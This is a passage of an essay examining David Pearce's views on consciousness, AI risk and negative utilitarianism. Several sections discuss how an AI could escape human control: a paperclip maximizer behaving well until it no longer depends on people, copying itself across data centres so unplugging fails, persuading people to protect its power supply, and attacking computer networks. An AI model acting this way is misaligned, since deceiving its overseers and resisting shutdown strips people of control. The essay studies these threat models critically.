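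Pearce accepts that superpositions in the brain would be extremely short-lived. He compares experience to a film whose frames pass far too fast for anyone to notice. Each frame is a superposition, and signals from the eyes select which frames the brain produces. He argues that if experience is the intrinsic nature of the physical, then even the briefest superposition is an experience.

This reply might be enough to defend the claim about experience, but it is a weaker defence of the claim about ability. Pearce has put the frame rate at 10¹³ or 10¹⁵ per second, whereas Tegmark's figure for neurons implies about 10²⁰. At Tegmark's rate, a nerve impulse lasting one millisecond would span 10¹⁷ frames. Light travels about three trillionths of a metre during one such frame, far less than the width of an atom. No neuron could affect another within a frame, so it is hard to see how a state that brief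 could help an animal cross a road.

Pearce also has to explain why the frames would form an orderly picture instead of noise. He appeals to quantum Darwinism, the physicist Wojciech Zurek's account of how some quantum states survive contact with their environment better than others. Pearce thinks a similar selection could favour orderly states in the brain, but says he is not capable of writing the paper that would show it.

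### An experiment that could refute it

Pearce stresses that all this is conjecture, and he says what would prove it wrong. In *Non-Materialist Physicalism*, he proposes using interferometry on networks of neurons grown in the laboratory. Interferometry detects a superposition by the interference pattern that its alternatives produce together. Pearce predicts that the pattern in neurons will match the structure of a perceived object, and his conjecture fails if researchers find only noise. A superposition alone would not confirm it, because the version of quantum mechanics he accepts predicts fleeting ones everywhere, even in a computer chip.

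The instruments for this do not exist yet. In a post collected in HedWeb's *Social Media Unsorted Postings* (2025), Pearce wrote that he had tried to design a version using "mini-brains", but "the technicalities proved too daunting". *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience*, by other researchers, outlines experiments on a related idea, that an experience arises whenever a superposition forms.

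If the experiment worked and Pearce turned out to be right about the brain, digital computers would have no minds, but they might still be able to defeat people.

### The simulation and the off switch

Pearce uses a parable to show how hard it would be for a machine to overpower humanity. Suppose people discover that they are software in a simulation run by beings in another world, and then become superintelligent overnight. To take over the other world, they would have to work out its physics from inside their own and understand the simulators better than the simulators understand themselves. They would also have to break out of confinement and get the simulators to mass-produce physical copies of them. Pearce compares this to video-game characters persuading the player to build them in real life. He doesn't rule out a takeover, but says the obstacles "might very well be insuperable".

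AI systems start from a much better position than the people in the parable, who know nothing about the world outside. Language models learn from a vast amount of text written by the people they would have to outwit. Pearce mentions this training himself when he explains why chatbots claim to be conscious. A program also runs on chips in the same world as its users, so it doesn't have to break into another one. It can act in that world once someone connects it to the internet or a robot arm.

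Pearce also argues that someone who disliked the machine could switch it off at the mains. To prevent this, he says, it would need to monitor and control people all over the world and persuade them in real time to protect its power supply. He thinks it could not do this by prediction, because computing what everybody will do is intractable.

Unplugging a machine would work if the program ran on one computer and the owner already distrusted it. But software is easy to copy, and unplugging one computer would not stop a program with copies in many data centres. People would also need a reason to unplug it. Bostrom's paperclip maximizer behaves well while it depends on humans, and by the time it turned on them it might have its own power supply.

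The machine would not have to predict everyone's behaviour either. A chess program, for example, searches for moves that leave it in a good position however its opponent replies.

### Winning without experience

Pearce asks separately whether a digital copy of a brain could reproduce its outward behaviour and whether it could reproduce its experience. He illustrates the difference with one of Garry Kasparov's chess games. You can replay every move from the written record without knowing what the pieces felt like, or whether there were any physical pieces at all.

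The paperclip argument requires only that a machine act effectively, and Pearce's example allows for effective action without experience. He suspects that a digital copy would fall short of the original in behaviour as well as experience, but this is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

The chess engine Stockfish is a simpler example. It beats every human player, and Pearce is confident that it experiences nothing. In a post on HedWeb (2026), he writes that "zombie Stockfish outperforms us all", even though binding gives most people an advantage over someone with simultanagnosia.

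Chess is a small world with fixed rules, so Stockfish's success at it does not show that a similar machine would do well elsewhere. Pearce accepts that a computer with unlimited time and memory could simulate the behaviour of anything that can be put into digital form, but he thinks real computers would be too slow to model a changing environment as animals do, just as they are too slow to factor 1,500-digit numbers. Engineers can test whether computers are too slow for this without settling what consciousness is.

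In 2025 Pearce said the burden of proof is on people who fear AI to show that consciousness is irrelevant or redundant to general intelligence. He finds this implausible because consciousness at least causes people to talk about it. But they don't need to show that consciousness does nothing in humans. A horse needs legs to run, but a car can overtake it on wheels. Similarly, brains might use consciousness to keep track of the world while machines use other methods. Pearce calls these methods "workarounds", but a paperclip maximizer could rely on them if they worked well enough.

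### How Pearce's expectations have held up

In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce expected computers to keep improving at formal reasoning, so AI's recent mathematical proofs don't contradict his view. His doubts were about robots, social understanding and predicting people's behavior.

He compared AlphaDog, a clumsy four-legged robot, with a bumblebee, which copes far better with a brain the size of a sesame seed. Machines still can't match a bee at that size, but they handle some open environments well. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities and found that the cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The cars have detailed maps and can ask remote staff for advice, but they track moving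 people and vehicles in real time, which the motion-blind woman could not do.

Household robots are less reliable. In *π0.5: a Vision-Language-Action Model with Open-World Generalization* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence reported testing its model in homes that were not in the training data. The robots cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in tasks lasting 10 to 15 minutes, though they sometimes failed. They were slow by human standards, but the results suggest that Pearce was describing an engineering problem that people are gradually solving.

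For social understanding, Pearce emphasised the nested thoughts on his list of criteria. Street and colleagues tested these in *LLMs Achieve Adult Human Performance on Higher-Order Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024). Adults and language models read seven short stories and judged whether statements about the characters' thoughts, nested up to six levels deep, were true or false. GPT-4, now an old model, roughly matched the adults overall and beat them at the sixth level. Answering questions about a story is easier than dealing with a suspicious person face to face, but Pearce had doubted that a classical computer could understand other minds at all.

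He also thought a machine would have great difficulty predicting what people do, because calculating the motion of every atom in their brains would take longer than the age of the universe, and people may change their behaviour when they learn of a prediction. But human forecasters face the same problems and get by with cruder methods, which a machine can also use. Binz and colleagues, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), trained a language model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The model predicted the choices of new participants better than psychologists' specialised models did in almost every experiment. These were laboratory tasks, so the results are only weak evidence of how well a machine could predict behaviour in politics or war.

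The ability to change people's minds would be more useful to a machine with the goal of staying switched on. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than human debaters 64 per cent of the time, excluding ties.

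In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues report much larger experiments, with nearly 77,000 people in Britain and 19 language models. Tailoring the arguments to each person made little difference. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive. The most persuasive models packed their messages with factual claims, though many of these were less accurate. These results are awkward for Pearce because they suggest that a machine can persuade people without much insight into their individual minds. However, changing someone's opinion on a policy is much easier than persuading them to guard a power station for a hostile AI.

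A machine could also bypass people by attacking their computers. The UK AI Security Institute reported in "GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date" (December 2026) that leading models can compromise simulated company networks without human help, in tests with no active defenders.

These results count against the idea that machines can't do such things without conscious experience. But none of them shows that an AI could overpower humanity, which would require many such abilities at once, over a long period and against people who were fighting back.

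### What Pearce says now

Pearce now partly accepts this. In 2026 he wrote on HedWeb that he had been "completely blindsided" by transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and that he is now "very cautious" about setting upper limits on zombie intelligence. In *The Biointelligence Explosion* he had compared computers to people who cannot read their own minds. He now accepts that future versions of the language model Claude may develop a functional counterpart of introspection, richer than the human kind, without experiencing anything.

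Pearce remains confident that AI on classical computers will never have a mind. When Elon Musk predicted that AI would beat humans in all fields by 2028, Pearce answered that digital zombies are "cognitively crippled by their very nature". His example was that they cannot explore the billions of kinds of experience that nobody has had yet, though a paperclip maximizer would not need to explore them.

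## Whether ending suffering should come before preventing AI catastrophe

Even if Pearce is wrong and a digital AI without consciousness could kill everyone, he could still argue that ending suffering matters more than preventing extinction. Whether he would be right depends partly on how bad extinction would be, and he disagrees with most people who worry about AI on that question.

In a 2025 interview on the BLTC Research website, Pearce said that all that matters ethically is to prevent, and eventually abolish, experience below hedonic zero. He referred to Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the torment of one child in a basement. A classical utilitarian, who adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, could accept this bargain if the city were happy enough, but Pearce would refuse it no matter how happy the city was.

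Pearce calls himself a "lexical" negative utilitarian, a label he says he learned from Wikipedia. A person with this view compares two futures by how much suffering they contain and considers happiness only to break a tie, much as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters match.

Pearce has a strong intuition that the worst agony is far more intense than the best pleasure, but he mentions some evidence against it. Rats that have not eaten for days will cross an electrified grid to stimulate their brain's reward system, but not to reach food. This may show only how badly they want the stimulation, since an animal can want something intensely without enjoying it much. Even if agony is more intense, that shows only that suffering should count for more than happiness. Pearce's ethics depends on the much stronger claim that no amount of happiness can make up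 for any suffering.

### Would Pearce press the button?

The philosopher R. N. Smart raised the standard objection in 1958. If only suffering matters, a ruler with a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly ought to use it. Modern versions replace the weapon with a button that ends all sentient life. Pressing it would end both suffering and happiness, while not pressing it would, on Pearce's forecast, lead to centuries more suffering followed by a blissful future. A lexical negative utilitarian must press it, because happiness counts only when two futures contain equal suffering, and these do not.

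In *The Imperative To Abolish Suffering*, Pearce (2019) asked himself the question and answered, "Let's just say I'd defer to the wisdom of the Buddha." He also reversed it, asking whether his critics would press an ON button that created an exact copy of the world, with all its suffering. Many people would hesitate, which suggests that they are less sure the world is good than they thought. But someone can refuse to create a second world without wanting to destroy the first, because the people in the first already exist and mostly want to go on living.

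Pearce came closer to a direct answer in the 2025 interview. He said that non-existence would have been better than life as evolution has made it, then added that "the world has no OFF switch" and that, "sad to say", the physics needed to build one is science fiction. He denies that he is plotting Armageddon, but he seems to regret that no such switch exists.

Pearce works on genetic reform instead for practical reasons. He argues that evolution has made most people love life, so a campaign to end it would fail and turn possible supporters into enemies. He called such advocacy "a dangerous distraction" on HedWeb in 2026. Healthier genes, by contrast, could win support from religious believers and people with many different ethical views. Human extinction would also leave wild animals to suffer without the only species that could ever help them.

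These are good reasons for a negative utilitarian to protect humanity in the real world. They do not apply to the imaginary button, which needs no supporters and leaves no animals behind. Pearce also argues that negative utilitarians should want a glorious future, because a dreary one would disappoint people and disappointment is a kind of suffering, but this argument works only if there are people to disappoint.

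In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) counts frustrated needs instead of unpleasant feelings, and so avoids having to endorse pressing the button. These needs include the need not to have one's autonomy overridden. When helping some people would frustrate the needs of others, Häyry postpones the verdict. This gives weight to people who want to live, but Pearce cannot adopt this theory while he holds that only experience matters.

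### Paperclips and utilitronium

The two kinds of utilitarian rank possible futures very differently:

| Future | Lexical negative utilitarian | Classical utilitarian |
|---|---|---|
| Humans die out and other animals survive | Bad, if humans would have ended animal suffering | Very bad, if the human future would have been happy |
| All sentient life ends painlessly | Better than any future that contains suffering | Very bad, if the future would have been happy overall |
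| A machine turns everything into paperclips | As good as painless extinction, apart from any suffering on the way | As bad as painless extinction, or worse |
| Life runs on gradients of bliss | Better than an empty universe | Good, but short of the maximum |
| Everything becomes utilitronium | Better still, because happiness breaks the tie | The best possible |

In *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, Pearce remarks that some value systems would count a universe of paperclips, the usual example of an AI catastrophe, as friendly to sentient beings. He cites the philosopher David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence is always a harm. Someone with that view would consider the paperclip universe a good outcome.

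Pearce thinks classical utilitarianism is a greater danger to humanity than negative utilitarianism. Once people have abolished suffering, a negative utilitarian has no duties left, but a classical utilitarian still has to produce as much happiness as possible. Because human bodies are an inefficient way to do that, a consistent classical utilitarian would turn all reachable matter, including people, into utilitronium.

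But the last row of the table is a problem for Pearce too. If only suffering matters, nobody has a duty to make utilitronium, but then a blissful civilisation is no better than an empty universe. The tiebreaker makes the civilisation better than the empty universe, but it also makes utilitronium better than the civilisation. He wants to accept the first ranking without the second, and his lexical view does not allow that. In 2026 he wrote that he was "personally relaxed" about whether the future holds varied pleasures or uniform bliss.

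Yudkowsky once proposed giving an AI the goal of doing what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. Pearce replies that if people want pleasure above all, an AI pursuing this goal might work that out and turn them into utilitronium. He has a similar worry about Elon Musk's proposal to make AI as truthful and curious as possible, because such an AI might discover better uses for matter than humans. This second worry is weaker, because a machine could find the best argument for classical utilitarianism without acting on it, and Pearce himself doubts that a digital zombie could appreciate the argument.

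Nobody knows how to make utilitronium, and until somebody does, classical utilitarians have good reason to keep humanity alive. A negative utilitarian with a biological weapon could act much sooner. So the classical view could be the more dangerous of the two only in the distant future.

### Human nature as the main threat

In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, which he last updated in 2016, Pearce writes that the biggest underlying threat to sentient life this century is the decision to leave human nature as it is, and he explicitly ranks this above runaway software. He argues that evolution shaped men to hunt and fight, and women to prefer powerful, competitive men. Men killed more than 100 million people in the twentieth century. The world now spends well over a trillion dollars a year on weapons, and Pearce thinks this century's death toll may be higher.

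He adds that he is not a genetic determinist and concedes that everyday violence has declined as liberal values spread. That decline happened without any change in human genes, which suggests that laws, trade and education can reduce violence much faster than biology can.

The biological remedies also have problems, as Pearce admits. Lifelong use of a safe version of the drug ecstasy might make people gentle, but few would agree to take it. Raising levels of oxytocin, a hormone that promotes trust, would make people easy to exploit for anyone who had not done the same. It can also make them more hostile to outsiders by binding them more closely to their own group. And a higher hedonic set-point, the centre of his programme, would not obviously cure aggression, since a conqueror could be cheerful, energetic and full of plans.

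His other argument links suffering to extinction. "Not everyone loves life so much they wish to preserve it," he writes. He thinks idealists are more likely to wipe out humanity than misanthropes or unstable dictators, and he names compassionate negative utilitarians with skills in bioweapons, nanotechnology or AI. In 2019 he added suicidal depressives to the list and asked how many would take the rest of the world with them if they could.

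Pearce offers no evidence on that question, and wanting to die is very different from wanting to kill. The argument about idealists is more plausible, since a single capable person might be enough. But genetic reform is a poor defence against a single person. It would have to reach almost everyone, and Pearce says that the old genomes will persist unless all prospective parents worldwide edit their children's. Happiness would not remove an idealist's motive either, because a very happy person could still conclude that the suffering of wild animals justifies ending life.

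The threat Pearce sees from humans also overlaps with the threat from AI. He expects that people may fight wars with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons linked to narrow AI. In 2026 he shared a Wall Street Journal report that chatbots could teach users to make biological weapons, and wondered whether negative utilitarians would soon be banned from using chatbots. If he is right about the threat from idealists with bioweapons, it is urgent to stop AI systems from helping them, and companies can work on that now.

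### The case for putting AI first

Bostrom made the best-known argument for putting extinction prevention first in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. If humanity survives and settles other star systems, it could support so many happy lives that even a small chance of losing them outweighs almost any delay in reaching that future. He calculated that, for a utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. On this view, ensuring humanity's survival comes first, and abolishing suffering can wait if necessary. A negative utilitarian would reject the calculation, because the happy lives Bostrom counts add nothing while suffering remains, and the delay could mean 10 million more years of suffering.

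Toby Ord, a philosopher who also works on existential risk, attacked the ethics behind that reply in the essay *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013). He objects that negative utilitarianism can recommend a change that is worse for everyone. For example, a strict negative utilitarian would have to prevent each person in a population from getting a pinprick, even if they would all gladly accept it in return for a lifetime of joy. Pearce could answer that people would suffer more from losing the joy than from the pinprick. That may be true of people who already exist, but it gives him no reason to create a joyful population whose lives would each include one pinprick.

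The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* replies in part by listing philosophers with similar views, including Ingemar Hedenius, who held that no good can make up for certain kinds of suffering. Limiting the rule to terrible suffering answers the pinprick objection but not the button objection, because the real future will contain plenty of terrible suffering.

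Ord also ranks the threats differently. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10 from AI that isn't aligned with human values, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. These are one person's judgements, but Pearce gives no probabilities for his ranking.

People can also put AI first because they care most about suffering, as do many researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, where Pearce sits on the advisory board, according to the EA Forum. They worry about s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Jesse Clifton's 2020 research agenda for the Center, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, examines how powerful AI systems could end up in destructive conflicts or carry out threats against each other. If one system threatened to create suffering to extort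 something from another, the outcome could be much worse than extinction, so someone with Pearce's ethics should fear this more than a paperclip-style AI.

Pearce takes some of these dangers seriously. Asked in 2025 whether such organisations should shut down, he answered on HedWeb, "no, but think before you publish". He explained that he doesn't dismiss s-risks that involve deliberate action, but writes little about them because he thinks the best way to prevent them is to abolish suffering. He believes his programme would remove the worst of them, though he admits this reasoning is "awfully convenient". It would do so only if abolition came first and if only biological beings can suffer.

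### If computers can suffer

Much of the disagreement among people who share Pearce's ethics depends on that last condition. Vinding writes in *Conversation with David Pearce about digital sentience and the binding problem* that the possibility of digital sentience matters greatly for what altruists should work on. If Pearce is right that computers have no minds, they can't suffer, however many there are, and the remaining work is to end suffering in animals and people. If he is wrong, a careless or hostile AI could run more suffering minds than have ever lived on Earth.

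Brian Tomasik, who helped found the organisation that became the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* that space settlement could multiply suffering, partly through simulations and other programs that can suffer.

Even a small chance that Pearce is wrong about digital sentience can matter a great deal. Suppose someone gives digital sentience a 5 per cent chance, and that suffering digital minds would outnumber suffering animals by a thousand to one. The expected number of suffering digital minds is then fifty times the number of suffering animals. These figures are invented, and this kind of sum can make almost any remote danger look overwhelming. But Pearce has not shown that the chance is small enough for altruists to ignore. He said in 2025 that if computers can have bound minds, the abolitionist project as he conceives it "would be transformed",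 and he has warned fellow sceptics to make sure they are not making a catastrophic moral error.

Even on Pearce's own theory, some machines could suffer. He told Vinding that artificial networks of living neurons could, and in 2026 he suggested that engineers might attach a sentient module of this kind to a digital AI. He is less worried about quantum computers, because he guesses that their experiences, if they have any at all, are no more likely to include pain than the taste of garlic. Vinding objected that pain has been very useful in biological evolution and might be useful again. Pearce answered that his view was an intuition, not a rigorous argument.

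### Too slow for an intelligence explosion

In *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, Pearce concedes that if an intelligence explosion is as close as some people claim, society is unlikely to raise everyone's hedonic set-point in time. Some forecasters now think it is very close. The AI Futures Project (November 2026), the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, reported in "Q3.5 Timelines Update" that all the update's authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

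A child born from an edited embryo in 2027 would turn eighteen in 2045. The AI forecasts may well be wrong, but even if they were off by decades, genetic reform would still come too late. Pearce said in 2025 that suffering has "at least several centuries left". His reasons were that embryo editing had stalled since the He Jiankui scandal, cultured meat was reaching shops very slowly, and nobody knew how long it would take to win consent for changing wild nature.

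Pearce would reply that these forecasts are about digital zombies, which he does not expect to become full-spectrum superintelligences. The concession is still a problem for his ranking. If human aggression is dangerous because people have modern weapons, and AI makes those weapons easier to build, the danger will peak long before genetic changes can reduce it.

Parts of his programme could be done much sooner. In 2019 he said the most urgent priority was to close factory farms and slaughterhouses, which needs no genetic technology. Animals in them are suffering now, whereas an AI catastrophe may never happen. This is a better argument for working on suffering today than anything in his ranking of threats, and people can accept it without believing that human extinction would be good or that AI is harmless.

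### Using AI to end suffering

Recent progress in AI led Pearce to ask in 2026 whether AI could end suffering this century instead of over the hundreds of years he had expected. He fears the idea is utopian because the political obstacles are so large, but he finds the technical ones far less daunting than he did thirty years ago. He hopes for a system that would design combinations of genes for lifelong well-being, a counterpart to AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He thinks changing a dozen or so genes, including *FAAH*, could make unpleasant experience trivial, though he concedes that moods depend on many genes and that each gene affects many other things.

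After that, Pearce expects AI to watch over every cubic metre of the planet, so that wild animals neither starve nor eat each other. If there is suffering on other planets, he thinks only digital AI from Earth could reach it, because humans are not suited to such journeys. He suspects there is no life capable of suffering within reach. In 2019 he said that nobody yet knew whether it was safe to hand this kind of responsibility to digital zombies.

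The plan for wild animals conflicts with Pearce's doubts about an AI takeover. He has argued that a hostile machine would struggle to monitor and control people all over the world. But a machine that managed every cubic metre of the planet would already have much of that power, because people would have given it the sensors and tools for the job.

Such a machine could also end suffering by killing everything that can suffer, since that is the quickest way. Pearce has asked whether AI might "end suffering in the wrong way", and says this is one reason he talks so much about bliss, which makes clear that he wants paradise and not oblivion. That may reassure people, but it does not make a machine pursue the right goal. Its designers would have to get it to protect the beings whose suffering it was ending, even when killing them would be easier. AI safety researchers are trying to solve this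 problem, so anyone who wants AI to abolish suffering needs them to succeed first.

Pearce thinks that if engineers had a sound theory of consciousness, they could reliably build an AI that detects sentient beings and treats them well without having experiences itself. His own theory of consciousness is still untested because nobody can perform the experiment it requires.

Pearce remains sceptical of most warnings about AI. In 2026, under the heading "on a zombie apocalypse", he wrote that a few AI risks are too nasty to put in print, "but most are moonshine". He does not name the few, so it is hard to judge whether he has the balance right. A year earlier he had said that he doubted an existential threat but did not mean to play down the risks from AI, some of which people have "barely glimpsed".

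Pearce wants to use AI against suffering and is amazed by what it can do, but in these posts he calls for neither a pause in AI development nor a faster pace. When Musk announced that the Singularity had begun, Pearce replied that "it's all just rearranging the deckchairs" until life gets better for most sentient beings.
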